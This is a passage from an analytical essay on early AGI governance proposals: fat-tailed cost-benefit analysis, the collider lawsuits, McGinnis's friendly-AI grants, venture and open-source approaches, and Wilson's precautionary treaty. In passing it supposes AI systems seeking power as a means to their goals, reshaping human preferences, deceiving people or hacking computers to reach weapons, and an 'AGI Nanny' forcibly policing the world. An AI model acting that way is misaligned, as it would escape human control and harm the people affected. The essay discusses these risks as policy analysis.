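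As a simplified example, suppose that each tenfold fall in consumption is ten times less likely than the one before, but makes an extra dollar a hundred times more valuable. Each further fall then adds ten times as much as the last to the expected value of a future dollar, so the sum grows without limit. People would apparently give up almost everything today to secure a little more in the worst cases. If the probabilities fall fast enough, the remote outcomes stop mattering and the sum is finite. Otherwise, Weitzman showed, any finite answer must come from a limit that the analyst sets on how bad extinction is, and the answer is very sensitive to that limit. He did not recommend unlimited spending.

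William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, objected to the assumption about welfare. Bailey's *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk* reports his argument that the theorem implies the world would pay $10 trillion to avoid a 1 in 100 billion chance of an asteroid strike. That values human survival at more than a billion times Posner's $600 trillion. Nordhaus said people actually spend only about $4 million a year on asteroids. Posner had used the same figure as evidence that people spend far too little. Low spending could reflect people's preferences or their neglect of the risk, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

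AGI raises a further difficulty that neither economist had to face. A ban would also have a fat tail, because AGI might prevent pandemics or other disasters that could end civilisation. Since the expected loss is infinite with or without a ban, the calculation can't rank the two options.

### Colliders in court

A few people asked judges to stop the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva. In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued the US Department of Energy, which had helped pay for it, in a federal court in Hawaii. They feared the collider might create strangelets, or black holes that might swallow the Earth. According to Arvidsson's (2023) thesis on the dispute, they relied on the precautionary principle and on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an environmental study before any major federal action.

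The court dismissed the case that September for lack of jurisdiction, because the American share of the project was too small to make it a major federal action. It did not decide whether the collider was safe. In 2010, when the collider was already running, an appeals court upheld the dismissal for lack of standing. To have standing, a plaintiff must show a real injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy, and a speculative fear of future harm did not count as an injury.

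The standing rule is sensible because without it, anyone with a frightening theory could sue to stop any activity. But it works badly for extinction, because the harm is speculative until it happens, and then no one would be left to bring a case. Germany's constitutional court gave a more useful reason when it rejected a similar complaint in 2010. It held that plaintiffs must give a coherent account of how a feared disaster could happen, however large it would be, and that general distrust of physics is not enough.

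Eric Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, wanted courts to do better than this, because he thought another such case might soon come and be harder to dismiss. He wrote the dispute up as a teaching case and showed how the usual test for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to stop, fails. Posner had expressed that test as a formula in a 1986 judgment. A court should grant the injunction if the plaintiff's harm, multiplied by the probability that refusing it would be a mistake, exceeds the defendant's harm, multiplied by the probability that granting it would be a mistake. If the harm is the end of the world, almost any probability is enough, so the plaintiff wins by making the most extreme claim.

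Johnson proposed that judges examine the people and the process behind the science, since they can't settle the science itself. A judge can ask whether the theory is well enough established to support the experts' confidence, whether the calculations might contain mistakes, whether the experts took outside criticism seriously, and whether they had something to gain. These questions were relevant to the Large Hadron Collider because the argument for its safety had changed over time. Physicists had first said that accelerators were too weak to make black holes. When new theories suggested that the collider might make them, the main reassurance became that they would evaporate at once. Later work added an argument from the survival of dense stars. A judge could reasonably ask why each earlier argument had seemed sufficient, although the changes don't show that the machine was dangerous, and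 the last argument was stronger than the first.

Official bodies were no more consistent than courts. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science Experiment Risk*, observed that American regulators often act when a private company's product has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. The Department of Energy was more tolerant of its own nuclear experiments. Posner estimated a 1 in 10 million chance per year that the Brookhaven collider would kill all six billion people, which amounts to an expected 600 deaths a year. The comparison supports his demand for outside review even if his probability was a thousand times too high, since an expected 0.6 deaths a year is still far above one in a million.

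### What the tools implied for AGI

A rough calculation suggests that cost-benefit analysis could justify banning AGI over a small chance of extinction. Suppose AGI would bring benefits worth $1 trillion a year, which is an invented and probably low figure. If twelve billion lives are at stake and each is valued at $7 million, a ban is worthwhile when it lowers the annual chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 84,000. Anyone who shared Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's fears would have thought the danger much greater than that, while most of the AAAI panel would presumably have thought it smaller. The case for a ban therefore depends on a probability that neither side could measure.

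The benefit of a ban depends on how much it lowers the risk, as with Parson's point about the next dollar. If a ban in one country moved the research to another, the first country would lose the research's benefits without saving anyone, however dangerous AGI was. A particle accelerator is relatively easy to ban because it is huge, expensive and publicly funded, so a government can stop it by withdrawing the money. AGI research was harder to ban in 2004 because a project needed only some programmers and ordinary computers.

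Cheap precautions do much better under the same test. On those figures, $10 million a year for safety research would pay for itself if it cut the annual chance of extinction by 1 in 8 billion. Many useless programmes would also appear to pass such an easy test, so somebody must still judge whether the research would achieve anything. A later essay, *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, argues that many precautions against catastrophe pass a standard cost-benefit test, and warns that giving full weight to future generations would demand extreme sacrifices that voters would not accept.

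Most of the people who developed these tools had reasons not to try them on AGI. Sunstein and Weitzman were writing mainly about climate change, which had measurements, treaties and an active political debate. Posner thought AI was too far off. Judges need a defendant who is about to do something. The collider had an owner and a start date, and its physicists had published safety reports that critics could dispute. AGI research had none of these. It also took place mostly in companies and universities, so someone suing as Sancho did would usually have had no federal action to challenge.

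## Why did John McGinnis want to fund friendly AI instead of regulating AI?

Posner had left AI out of his calculations because he thought it was decades away. Six years later, McGinnis argued that AI policy was the most important technology policy in *Accelerating AI*, a short essay published on 19 April 2010 in the online companion to Northwestern University's law review. He was responding to fears that people would lose control of intelligent machines and that computerised weapons would make war more destructive. He thought both fears were exaggerated and that regulation was the wrong response to either.

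### The argument in steps

McGinnis did not number his premises, but his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Strong AI is plausible.
2. A country that gives up AI research alone hands an advantage to worse governments.
3. No international body could verify a worldwide ban.
4. A national ban would fail too, because the research is cheap and the rewards are large.
5. Researchers have a realistic prospect of building friendly AI.
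6. Public money would help friendly AI arrive ahead of more dangerous kinds.
7. The government should therefore fund friendly AI instead of prohibiting or heavily regulating AI.

McGinnis thought strong AI depended on whether something other than a brain can think, whether computers become powerful enough, and whether programmers learn to write the software. The philosopher John Searle denied that a machine manipulating symbols could be the equivalent of a mind. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese but gives sensible answers in it by following written instructions for handling the characters. McGinnis preferred the reply that the whole system of person and instructions understands Chinese. His argument didn't require settling this dispute, since a machine that solved problems without understanding them would be just as useful to an army and just as dangerous. As evidence of progress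 in software, he cited computers that could beat the best chess players and cars that could drive themselves through city traffic. This is thin evidence for general intelligence, but he claimed only that strong AI was plausible.

His claim about worse governments rests on his view that the United States keeps the world at peace, and has good reason to, because it gains more from peace than other countries do. Its armed forces already depended on computing, with 180 Predator drones in use at the end of 2007, up from ten in 2001. If the United States gave up AI, rogue states would have a stronger reason to develop it. McGinnis also expected military robots to save lives, because an army with none of its own soldiers at risk can use stun guns. Readers who distrust American power will reject part of this argument, but they can still accept that a government is unlikely to give up a military advantage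 its rivals can keep.

A treaty would solve that problem if everyone obeyed it, but McGinnis thought nobody could check whether they did. He thought it difficult or impossible to make countries such as Iran and North Korea give up nuclear arms, even though a bomb requires relatively few technologies, a large plant and more money than most groups other than states can raise. He expected strong AI to be harder still to police, because there were many possible routes to it and people could do the research "in a garage". That fairly described much AI research in 2010, before the leading systems needed so much computing power that inspectors could look for it.

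McGinnis expected a ban within a single country to fail because of the profits from AI. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, added that lawmakers could not define what to ban. They would have to decide how clever a search engine, a call-centre chatbot or a cleaning robot could be before it counted as a step towards AGI. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise tests to distinguish ordinary AI products from steps towards AGI, but had reached no definite conclusion.

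These arguments are mostly about bans, but McGinnis also used them against "heavy" regulation and gave little separate argument against it. A safety rule that applied only to large companies or publicly funded laboratories would not have to be enforced in anyone's garage. He could reply that any rule that slowed American research would help America's rivals, but the case against regulation would then depend on how much a particular rule slowed research, and he did not discuss particular rules.

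McGinnis was also scornful of the oath that Joy wanted scientists to take. He gave four reasons why it would fail:

- Many scientists would refuse to take it because they did not share Joy's forecast.
- Governments that needed better computing for defence would not let their scientists keep it.
- Private industry would pay people well to ignore it.
- Scientists who sincerely wanted to comply would not know how, because nobody could predict which discoveries would move AI forward.

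The difficulty of prediction is the strongest of these objections, because an oath would fail for this reason even if everyone took it and meant to keep it. The other three show that an oath would not be enough on its own, but Joy had also called for inspections. Prediction is a problem for McGinnis's own plan too, because reviewers who cannot tell which research leads to dangerous AI will also struggle to tell which research leads to friendly AI.

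### Grants on the medical model

McGinnis conceded that the government did not know enough to write clear requirements for a friendly AI project, or even to describe the finished product. He therefore doubted that a prize would work. A prize needs a difficult but feasible goal that judges can measure, and nobody could say what would count as winning or as getting halfway.

McGinnis preferred grants like those of the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would read the proposals and choose projects designed both to advance AI and to include appropriate safeguards. The programme would start small and cheap, and grow only once it had shown that it advanced the goals of friendly AI.

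Grants suit a vague goal better than prizes do, because reviewers can support several approaches and change their minds later. But to decide whether to expand the programme, the government would have to judge whether the early grants had brought friendly AI closer, without the measure of success that McGinnis said was missing. Reviewers would also find capability easier to judge than safety, because they could test a program's abilities by running it but could not test a safeguard meant for a machine that did not yet exist.

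The choice of the NIH also makes funding resemble regulation. Biologists who took NIH money had to follow the Asilomar guidelines, and a panel that refused money to AI projects without safeguards would impose a similar condition. McGinnis described peer review as an alternative to regulation for technical questions that officials cannot reduce to rules. It would still regulate people who wanted the money, though not those who could do without it.

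McGinnis relied on the Singularity Institute, later MIRI, for much of his account of friendly AI. He agreed with the institute that relinquishment was infeasible, but in a footnote he disagreed with it about the government's role. He read the institute as wanting the government to leave AI alone, whereas he thought friendly AI needed public support to gain "the momentum to triumph" over less friendly versions.

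McGinnis kept this position in a later book, *Accelerating Democracy*. David, an algorithmic trader, reviewed the book in *Technologies of Future Governments and Electorates* and complained that it took the ideas of people around the institute at face value and overlooked the rest of AI research. David also objected that the institute sought mathematical proofs of safety, which might never succeed. Cosmic rays, for example, could alter the hardware of a machine whose software was provably friendly. This objection is weaker against McGinnis's 2010 essay, which defined friendly AI by its goal and left the method open.

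### AI as an aid to democracy

Apart from preventing a catastrophe, McGinnis wanted to spend public money on AI because he thought technology was changing faster than voters and legislators could understand it. Few people saw any risk when machines may first have started to warm the planet, and a scientist who raised the possibility in the 1930s still seemed eccentric. Newer technologies might leave much less time to recognize a danger. Better AI could search large amounts of data for links between policies and their consequences, and run simulations in which researchers changed some of the facts to see what followed. He compared this use of AI to a fire alarm, and he also expected it to calm unjustified fears that might otherwise stop useful inventions.

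McGinnis thought this made AI different from biotechnology and nanotechnology, which create new risks without helping anyone assess them. It also responds to Marchant's worry that law moves slowly, because governments that could not slow technology down might at least learn to analyse it faster.

The argument works better for ordinary AI than for friendly AI. McGinnis wrote that computers could help in this way even if they never surpassed human intelligence, so a government that wanted better analysis could pay for data tools and leave strong AI alone. David similarly argued that research on friendly AI was mostly mathematical logic and would give governments nothing useful for decades. He wanted far more of the grants to go to machine learning, in which computers solve clearly defined problems. One of his examples was software that would match a voter's beliefs to the candidates on a ballot.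 Advice from an AI about the dangers of AI would also be of little use until people had another way to know the system was safe.

McGinnis seems to have put more weight on these benefits by the time of the book. According to Law & Liberty's *Achieving Democracy with Technological Change*, he argued in the book that the potential gains from AI more than offset its dangers. In his essay, he had said that friendly AI could remove the existential danger altogether. The book's claim is riskier because it is hard to weigh gains against a loss that would leave nobody to enjoy them.

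### Would the grants have made AI safer?

The panels would fund only projects that advanced AI, so every grant would fund some work on capability along with some on safety. If other developers copied the capability and left out the safeguards, the programme would make dangerous AI arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare.

One possible reply is that extra funding would have little effect on when AGI arrives. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarises a poll in which Baum and colleagues questioned 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI. Their median estimate gave AI an even chance of passing a Turing test by 2040. When they were asked to imagine $100 billion of extra funding, their predictions changed by only a few years, though a typing error turned the sum into $1 billion for some of them. On those estimates, a modest grant programme would have made almost no difference. But these were guesses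 by a few people with a special interest in AGI. If they were right, they also undermine McGinnis's plan, because money that hardly speeds up research cannot give friendly AI much of a lead. He would have to argue that grants affect which kind of AI people build more than when they build it.

Goertzel and Pitt had a better reply. They wanted serious work on AGI to begin soon because computers and programming tools kept improving, so the same ideas would lead to slower progress then than ten or twenty years later. Slow progress would let researchers study each new system and revise their ideas about safety before building the next.

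Whether this works depends on how long AGI takes to build. Suppose a project started in 2012 needs thirty years, while one started in 2032 with better tools needs twelve. The early project finishes in 2042, only two years before the late one, and gives researchers eighteen more years of experience with working systems. But if the early project needs only fifteen years, it finishes seventeen years before the late one and provides just three extra years of experience. Starting early is therefore worthwhile only if poor tools would delay AGI for decades.

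A government could avoid much of the problem by funding only safety research. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that public funding could help progress on safety outpace progress on capability. McGinnis required his projects to advance both safety and capability, presumably because a safe design would not protect anyone if people did not want to use it.

McGinnis believed friendly AI was feasible because of an argument about evolution. Animals put themselves and their relatives first because those that did so left more descendants. AI would not have that history, so he thought it a mistake to assume that it would try to take power. He allowed for exceptions, such as a desire for power that emerged unexpectedly, or a design process in which versions of an AI advanced by defeating one another. He thought the greatest problem was that AI might be indifferent to human welfare. He considered this "much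 more easily cured" than malevolence, because people can program a machine to weigh human values.

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought friendly AI would be difficult to build for several reasons. Philosophers have not found a statement of human values that a very powerful machine could safely follow. A machine that tried to satisfy as many preferences as possible might alter people's brains so that they wanted only what was easy to provide. A machine that had most human values but did not value novelty might fill the solar system with minds that repeat one pleasant experience forever. The argument from evolution does not help here, because an indifferent machine could still seek power as a means to its goals.

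McGinnis could reply that his friendly AI does not need to know what makes a life good, only to avoid harming people or limiting their freedom. This is a fair answer to the example about novelty, since a machine that leaves people alone need not understand what they enjoy. But it would still have to recognise harm in situations its programmers had never imagined. As James Miller observed, people's sense of what counts as murder goes beyond anything they can write down, which is why laws need judges. McGinnis's confidence also conflicts with his doubts about prizes. If nobody could define friendly AI clearly enough to judge a contest, programmers could not simply write the definition into a machine.

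He also hoped that friendly AI would keep a head start in computing power and help people deal with dangerous AI from elsewhere. His point about garages counts against this, because if small groups can make progress cheaply, they can also catch up, especially if they can read publicly funded results. A government that cannot detect secret research also cannot be sure that its own AI is ahead. Developers who leave out safeguards may also move faster. Goertzel and Pitt hoped that a community of AGIs would keep its members in line, but they admitted that it would offer no protection if one member suddenly became far more powerful than the rest.

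But the head start might not have to last long. If an AGI can improve itself quickly, the first friendly one could soon be too far ahead for any rival to catch. Goertzel and Pitt described one version of this, an "AGI Nanny" with at least human intelligence and the power to watch and police the world. It would forcibly prevent anyone from building highly advanced AI until people knew how to build it safely. They saw no reason in principle why it could not work, but they did not know how it could come to power ethically, and they worried that it might behave unpredictably.

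McGinnis did not say how friendly AI would stop other kinds of AI. If it found and shut down every dangerous project, it would be enforcing the worldwide ban he thought impossible, probably with more surveillance than any treaty inspector would have had.

### Venture capital and open source

Shane Legg had proposed his venture-style fund for safe AGI in 2009, before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind. He thought the Singularity Institute wanted a single, centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system, and he expected this to fail because it relied entirely on one project. His organisation would instead back several teams while developing general ideas about safety. Once a team began to make serious progress, the organisation would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

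McGinnis's panels would ask about safeguards before funding a project, whereas Legg would leave most of the safety work until a team was succeeding. Legg's approach would let safety researchers study a real design instead of an imaginary one. But the team would have chosen its basic design by then, and if that design proved unsafe, the funding organisation would have to abandon its most successful investment. The organisation would also have no control over teams it did not fund.

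Venture funds for AI safety now exist, and *AI Safety & Entrepreneurship* lists several, including Lionheart Ventures and Juniper Ventures. Ralston, in *Accelerating Safely*, introduced the Safe AI Fund, which invests in young companies working on AI safety or security and helps them find customers. These funds differ in purpose from Legg's organisation, because he wanted to support the teams that might build AGI so that he could influence their designs. A company that sells safety products depends on other developers choosing to buy them.

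Goertzel and Pitt favored open development. They were working on OpenCog, an AGI project whose code anyone could read and change, and they thought outside programmers and theorists would find faults that a closed team would miss. They also distrusted small groups that claimed to know what was best for everyone. Even a well-meaning group might lose control of its work if outsiders used force, a member defected or someone subverted its leaders. Goertzel and Pitt aimed to improve the odds of safety, which they did not expect any method to guarantee. They suggested, for example, that developers teach an AGI ethics in stages, give it stable goals, and keep people closely involved while it first learned to improve itself.

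Open development gives up the head start that McGinnis wanted, because anyone who can inspect the code can also copy it. Goertzel and Pitt recognised that terrorists might turn an open AGI project into something very destructive. They found some reassurance in how rarely terrorist groups use dangerous technical knowledge that is already public, apparently because few of their members have the engineering skill. This is less reassuring for AGI than for most technologies, since people need far less skill to run a finished program than to build a weapon from a textbook. Openness can also be combined with regulation, and Sotala and Yampolskiy mention another researcher, Bill Hibbard, who supported both.

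### Later arguments and public money

In 2017, after Elon Musk urged American state governors to support regulators for AI, McGinnis wrote *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence* for Law & Liberty. He again called for grants for friendly AI, but he now worried mainly about China, whose large population gave it more data for training AI. He wanted the United States to offer permanent residence, after security checks, to people with doctorates and to foreign students admitted to doctoral programmes in computer science.

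This version of the argument puts speed ahead of safeguards. More computer scientists would advance every kind of AI, friendly or not. McGinnis replied that malevolent AI was more likely to come from less free societies, where researchers would face less criticism for developing it. That may be true of AI designed to do harm. But researchers in any country could build indifferent AI by mistake, so his reply is less convincing for that kind, which he had earlier called the greatest problem.

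Britain later tried something close to McGinnis's grant programme. *Safeguarded AI* describes a project of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research. The project aims to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, much as McGinnis hoped friendly AI would. ARIA also wants numerical safety guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aircraft, which is a more definite goal than McGinnis thought possible in 2010.

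One part of the programme, with applications due by 2 January 2025, offered £3.4 million for economists, lawyers, and social and political scientists to study how such systems could fit into society. ARIA also considered sharing the cost of research with other countries. It planned to place all the work for another part in a single British organisation with strong security and to keep much of it unpublished by default. This would make it harder for rivals to copy publicly funded results, but it is the kind of closed development that Goertzel and Pitt distrusted.

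The £3.4 million fits the modest start McGinnis recommended, but it covers only one part of one national programme, not total government spending on AI safety by 2025–26. The British programme shows that a government was willing to pay for this kind of research, but it did not fully test his plan, in which the United States would fund friendly AI instead of regulating AI and keep friendly AI ahead of more dangerous systems.

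## Could an international treaty have covered AGI?

McGinnis dismissed a worldwide ban on AI because he thought nobody could check whether states were obeying it. Three years later Grant Wilson, a law graduate working on catastrophic risk, proposed a binding treaty under which an international body could restrict or suspend dangerous research in bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought it was possibly the most detailed proposal for AGI regulation up to then. Most of that detail concerns institutions, and only about four pages deal with AI.

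Wilson based the proposal on three premises:

1. The three technologies pose a risk of global catastrophe or human extinction.
2. Existing international rules either do not apply to them or do too little to reduce the risk.
3. A treaty built on the precautionary principle could reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

He thought the AI of 2012 was nowhere near dangerous. He had in mind future risks, such as a fault in a machine that manages nuclear weapons, or a superintelligent system whose goals conflict with people's interests. He counted AI as a catastrophic risk even if the chance of disaster was enormously low. This standard makes his first premise very hard to deny, since nobody could show that the chance was zero, but it would also cover almost any technology that someone can imagine ending the world. The treaty's experts would therefore have to decide which risks were serious.

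Wilson did not know the AI field well. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), where he worked, posted his article before publication. The article described the Singularity Institute, one of his main sources on AI, as a developer of AI that taught students and executives. A reader pointed out that this was wrong, and GCRI corrected the text.

### What existing law covered

Wilson tested his second premise only for bioengineering, because he thought it was the only one of the three technologies that could cause a catastrophe immediately. He looked mainly at three treaties. The Convention on Biological Diversity requires members to control the risks from modified organisms but does not specify how, and it has no means of enforcement. The Cartagena Protocol, which supplements it, deals mostly with organisms that cross borders in trade. If a modified virus escaped from a laboratory, the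 government responsible would have to notify the countries in danger, but only after the escape. The Biological Weapons Convention exempts work with a peaceful purpose and does not provide for inspections.

He also considered the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's suggestion that engineering a new human species might be a crime against humanity. Wilson thought it probably was not, because the crime requires an attack directed against civilians, and the scientists would be trying to help people. The same reasoning would apply to a company that built an AGI in the hope of curing disease.

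Wilson simply asserted that international law left AI essentially unregulated. He was probably right, but the bioengineering treaties suggest a more specific problem. A treaty modelled on the Biological Weapons Convention would have exempted nearly all AGI research because its purpose was peaceful.

Lawyers had already asked whether weapons treaties covered nanotechnology. Howard (2002), in *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, called for an "Inner Space Treaty" to deal with new nanotechnology weapons. Robert Pinson (2004) examined whether the biological and chemical weapons conventions already prohibited nanotechnology. Wilson cited Pinson's warnings that nanotechnology might produce weapons more powerful than any existing ones and very hard to detect, and that rogue states would have a monopoly if only the other states gave the technology up.

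Evan Wallach, a judge on the United States Court of International Trade, examined the chemical weapons question at length in *A Tiny Problem with Huge Implications* (Wallach, 2009). He started from a scenario written by an American army institute, in which attackers throw canisters at a column of soldiers, who die with the symptoms of nerve gas while their chemical detectors show nothing. Wallach concluded that the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 clearly covers very small particles of a banned substance and very small devices that carry it. He was less certain that it covers a "nanomimic", a machine that harms the body as a poison would without being one of the banned chemicals.

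The 1993 convention incorporates the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which extends the ban on poison gas to "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". Wallach thought this made an extremely strong case that nanomimics were already illegal, and that a government arguing otherwise would be close to bad faith. He still advised states to amend the convention to rule out that argument.

This kind of interpretation would not have brought AGI under an existing treaty. A nanomimic falls under the old ban because it does what poison gas does, but no treaty banned anything that did what AGI would do. Nasu and Faunce (2010), in *Nanotechnology and the International Law of Weaponry*, found that arms control treaties tend to be too narrow to deal with new weapons, while the general principles of humanitarian law are too broad. Both bodies of law also concern weapons and their use in war, so they would not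 have covered a civilian laboratory trying to build a general-purpose machine, however dangerous the machine was.

### Why one treaty for three technologies?

Wilson expected the three technologies to merge. An advanced AI might design new nanotechnology, for example, or a weapon might combine an engineered organism with a nanoparticle that releases it only when it detects certain genetic traits. Separate treaties would leave people arguing about which one applied. A single treaty would also give the public one place to debate which risks to accept, and states could extend it to new technologies without starting again. He rejected amending existing treaties because their drafters had not been thinking about global catastrophes and states would have to transform the treaties completely.

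The convergence argument is reasonable for borderline cases, but it does not show that the same controls would suit all three technologies. A laboratory can keep a virus behind sealed doors and train its staff to handle samples, but those measures are of little use against a program that people can copy. Combining the technologies in one treaty is also politically risky, because governments willing to accept rules on pathogens might reject the whole treaty over its provisions on AI.

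On the other hand, governments in 2013 probably would not have negotiated a treaty about AGI alone, when most AI researchers saw no danger. Perhaps the only way to get AI into a treaty was to include it in one that states might want for other reasons.

Wilson also insisted that the treaty be global. He cited Richard Seed, an American physicist who wanted to clone a human being and threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan if the United States made it illegal. A treaty that bound only some countries would also put their industries at a disadvantage, and might encourage a race in which developers gave up safeguards for speed.

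### Three ways to write precaution into a treaty

Wilson compared what different treaties oblige a state to do. For someone drafting a new treaty, this is more useful than the usual division of precautionary principles into weak and strong, which describes how much caution they demand.

The United Nations climate convention of 1992 uses what he called a negative form. Following the wording of the Rio Declaration, it provides that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone precautions. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the probability that human emissions were causing global warming at more than 90 per cent. Under the convention, a government should not use the remaining doubt as an excuse for doing nothing, but it may still do nothing for another reason, such as cost. The clause is also not binding, because it sets out only what states "should" do.

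A second form makes precaution an exception to another rule. The World Trade Organization's SPS Agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, normally limits how far a country can restrict imports on health grounds. When the scientific evidence is too limited to assess a risk, a country may adopt certain restrictions that would otherwise be illegal. Countries are allowed but not required to take this precaution, so their levels of protection differ.

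Wilson found the affirmative form in the rules of CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species. When the parties are uncertain about changing a species' protection, they must act in the best interest of conserving the species. Before they can remove all protection from a species on the strictest list, they must move it to a list with lighter controls and monitor it for a time.

If the negative form had applied to AGI, governments could not have cited a lack of proof of danger as a reason not to act, but they could have cited the expense of regulation. Under the trade exception, a government might have blocked imports of a foreign AI system while its neighbour went on building one. Only the affirmative form would have required every government to act. Wilson chose this form and wanted it to be binding, because an accident in any one country could harm all the others. He saw minor uses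 for the other two. Negative wording would remove an excuse for breaking the treaty's other rules, and a trade exception might let members restrict dangerous products.

He recognised that states would not accept heavy regulation of "entirely speculative" risks, so restrictions would begin only when the available data showed "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk exceeded the acceptable level. He took this test from a 2000 European Commission policy statement. The test protects his principle from the simplest version of Sunstein's objection, because a bare possibility of harm would not trigger restrictions. He did not require the experts to weigh the danger against the losses from a ban, though they could consider those losses when deciding how much risk was acceptable.

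### An AGI project before the experts

Wilson illustrated the procedure with swarms of microscopic robots that would search for oil underground. For a company trying to build an AGI, the treaty would have worked roughly like this:

1. The experts decide that AGI research is dangerous enough to require registration. The company registers its laboratory, gives notice of the work it plans, and opens its records to international inspectors.
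2. The experts study the available information, consider public comments, and find reasonable grounds for concern.
3. Every member state must regulate the work as the treaty requires, or prohibit it until researchers know more about the risk.
4. Those who want to continue must rebut the finding.
5. If enough member states think the experts are wrong, they can overrule them by a vote.

Wilson modelled the body of experts on the United States Environmental Protection Agency. It would include scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of civil society, and it could issue permits, set technical limits, ban a technology, and punish violations even if they had harmed nobody. One advantage of this design is that the treaty itself would not have to define AGI, which Goertzel and Pitt thought lawmakers could not do. The experts could not have defined it precisely either, but they could have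 started with a rough definition and changed it as the field developed, without states having to renegotiate the treaty.

The finding in the second step would have depended heavily on who the experts were, because in 2013 there were arguments that AGI was dangerous but hardly any data. A body that resembled the AAAI panel would probably have found no grounds for concern, while one that included Bostrom and Yudkowsky would probably have found some immediately. Wilson distrusted scientists who assess their own work, partly because CERN staff had written most of the safety reports on its collider. Yet he also wanted the experts to include specialists in each technology, and the AI specialists would mostly have come from the profession they were supposed to supervise. The lawyers and civil society members might have balanced the specialists, if they felt able to overrule them on a technical question.

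Rebutting the finding would have been even harder than making it. Nobody in 2013 could have shown that an AGI would be safe, because nobody knew how one would work. A temporary prohibition would therefore have lasted until safety research succeeded, and perhaps forever. Wilson also did not say whether a finding would apply to a technology or to a single project. A finding about AGI in general would have banned even a company that could prove its own system was safe, while findings about individual projects would have required the experts to find and examine every one.

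The treaty's voting rules might have put off the countries with the most advanced AI. Wilson wanted a simple or two-thirds majority to be able to change the treaty, even for members that had voted against the change. If all 193 members of the United Nations had joined, a simple majority of 97 could have bound the other 96. His model was the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. It lets a two-thirds majority lower the permitted amounts of chemicals it already controls, which is a much smaller power than adding a new technology.

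In *Emerging Technologies*, a popular version of the argument, Wilson (2012) accepted that countries would want a veto over the experts. A collective veto by majority vote would leave the system working, but if each country had its own veto, the one with the leading AGI project could block any restriction on that project.

### Failsafes and worst cases

Wilson saw that the experts might never be able to estimate some risks, even after extensive research. For these cases he borrowed Sunstein's idea of guarding against the worst outcome, whatever its probability, as long as the precaution is fairly cheap. His example, which is his only rule specifically about AI, would require developers to put an approved failsafe into any superintelligent AI with direct or indirect control over weapons.

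The rule is sensible but narrow. It covers a machine that an army connects to its missiles, but it may not cover one that seems harmless and later gains access to weapons by deceiving people or breaking into other computers. Reading "indirect control" broadly would cover both, because a superintelligent machine with an internet connection might be able to reach almost anything. But then nearly every such machine would need a failsafe, and nobody had designed one that would work against something cleverer than its designers. The rule would no longer be a minor precaution but would amount to a ban until someone invented a reliable failsafe.

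He also suggested restricting a technology until scientists could show how to keep an accident from becoming a global catastrophe. For instance, researchers might have to wait to synthesise certain deadly viruses until experts had proved that a vaccine worked. This approach fits AGI better because it would delay the dangerous work while allowing research on safeguards. But people would have had to decide in advance what counted as an adequate safeguard against AGI, and researchers did not agree on that.

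### Duties on laboratories and scientists

Much of Wilson's proposed treaty concerned the everyday conduct of dangerous laboratories, which would have to meet binding safety standards, protect their buildings and computers against theft, and accept regular inspection. States would allow only as many of these laboratories as their regulators could supervise. Wilson also liked a proposal by the Harvard biologist George Church to license the machines that make DNA, fit them with electronic locators, and program them to refuse dangerous sequences, though Wilson named no equivalent machine for AI.

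Scientists would receive compulsory training in the risks of their field and follow a code of conduct. Wilson compared the bodies that would enforce it to American bar associations, which lawyers must join and which require them to report serious misconduct by colleagues. A compulsory code has one advantage over Joy's oath, which is that it would also apply to unwilling scientists and private firms. It would not have answered McGinnis's strongest objection, that scientists could not tell which discoveries led towards dangerous AI. The experts could issue guidance, but they would have had the same difficulty.

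Another body would review sensitive publications. Wilson had in mind the 2011 bird flu experiments, in which scientists made the H5N1 virus spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals not to publish the details, but it had no legal power to stop them. Wilson also cited a 2005 article in which Kurzweil and Joy, who had been opponents five years earlier, criticised the American government for releasing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. They wanted an international agreement among scientific organisations on such data. Wilson wanted oversight to be compulsory, but reviewers would normally remove the dangerous details and let the rest of a paper be published.

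Reviewers can at least identify the genetic sequence that makes a virus deadly, but in 2013 they would have had much more trouble deciding what to remove from an AI paper, because no one knew which idea would matter. Open projects such as OpenCog would also have found it difficult to comply, since they published their code.

The public would have an unusually large role. Civil society groups would help draft the treaty and attend its conferences as observers, and the experts would have to consider public opinion before any major decision that was not urgent. Wilson thought this appropriate because the three technologies raise moral and religious questions as well as safety questions. Citizens might also be able to bring cases before a new international court, or before national "science courts" required to hear minority scientific opinions even when nobody could test them. That would remove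 the obstacle that stopped the collider lawsuits, but the court would then need its own way to reject hopeless cases.

### Inspection, penalties and states outside the treaty

McGinnis's objection about verification still applied. Wilson criticised the Biological Weapons Convention for lacking a formal way to check compliance. He reported that the Obama administration opposed a protocol to add inspections because it believed that states could easily disguise forbidden work as legitimate and that biotechnology was changing too quickly to monitor. Wilson's proposed treaty relied on similar inspections, but he did not answer the administration's objections. Inspectors would visit registered laboratories, so they would mostly see people who had obeyed the rule to register, and a secret AGI project did not need a high-security laboratory that might reveal it.

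He said more about penalties. Laboratories that broke the rules would pay substantial fines, governments would be liable for serious damage if they had failed to regulate properly, and the new court could issue injunctions. Liability for damage would be no use after extinction, and Wilson had made much the same criticism of a supplement to the Cartagena Protocol, which mainly provides redress after an organism has escaped. Fines for unsafe practice could apply before any damage occurred, but he did not explain what would happen if a government ignored the court.

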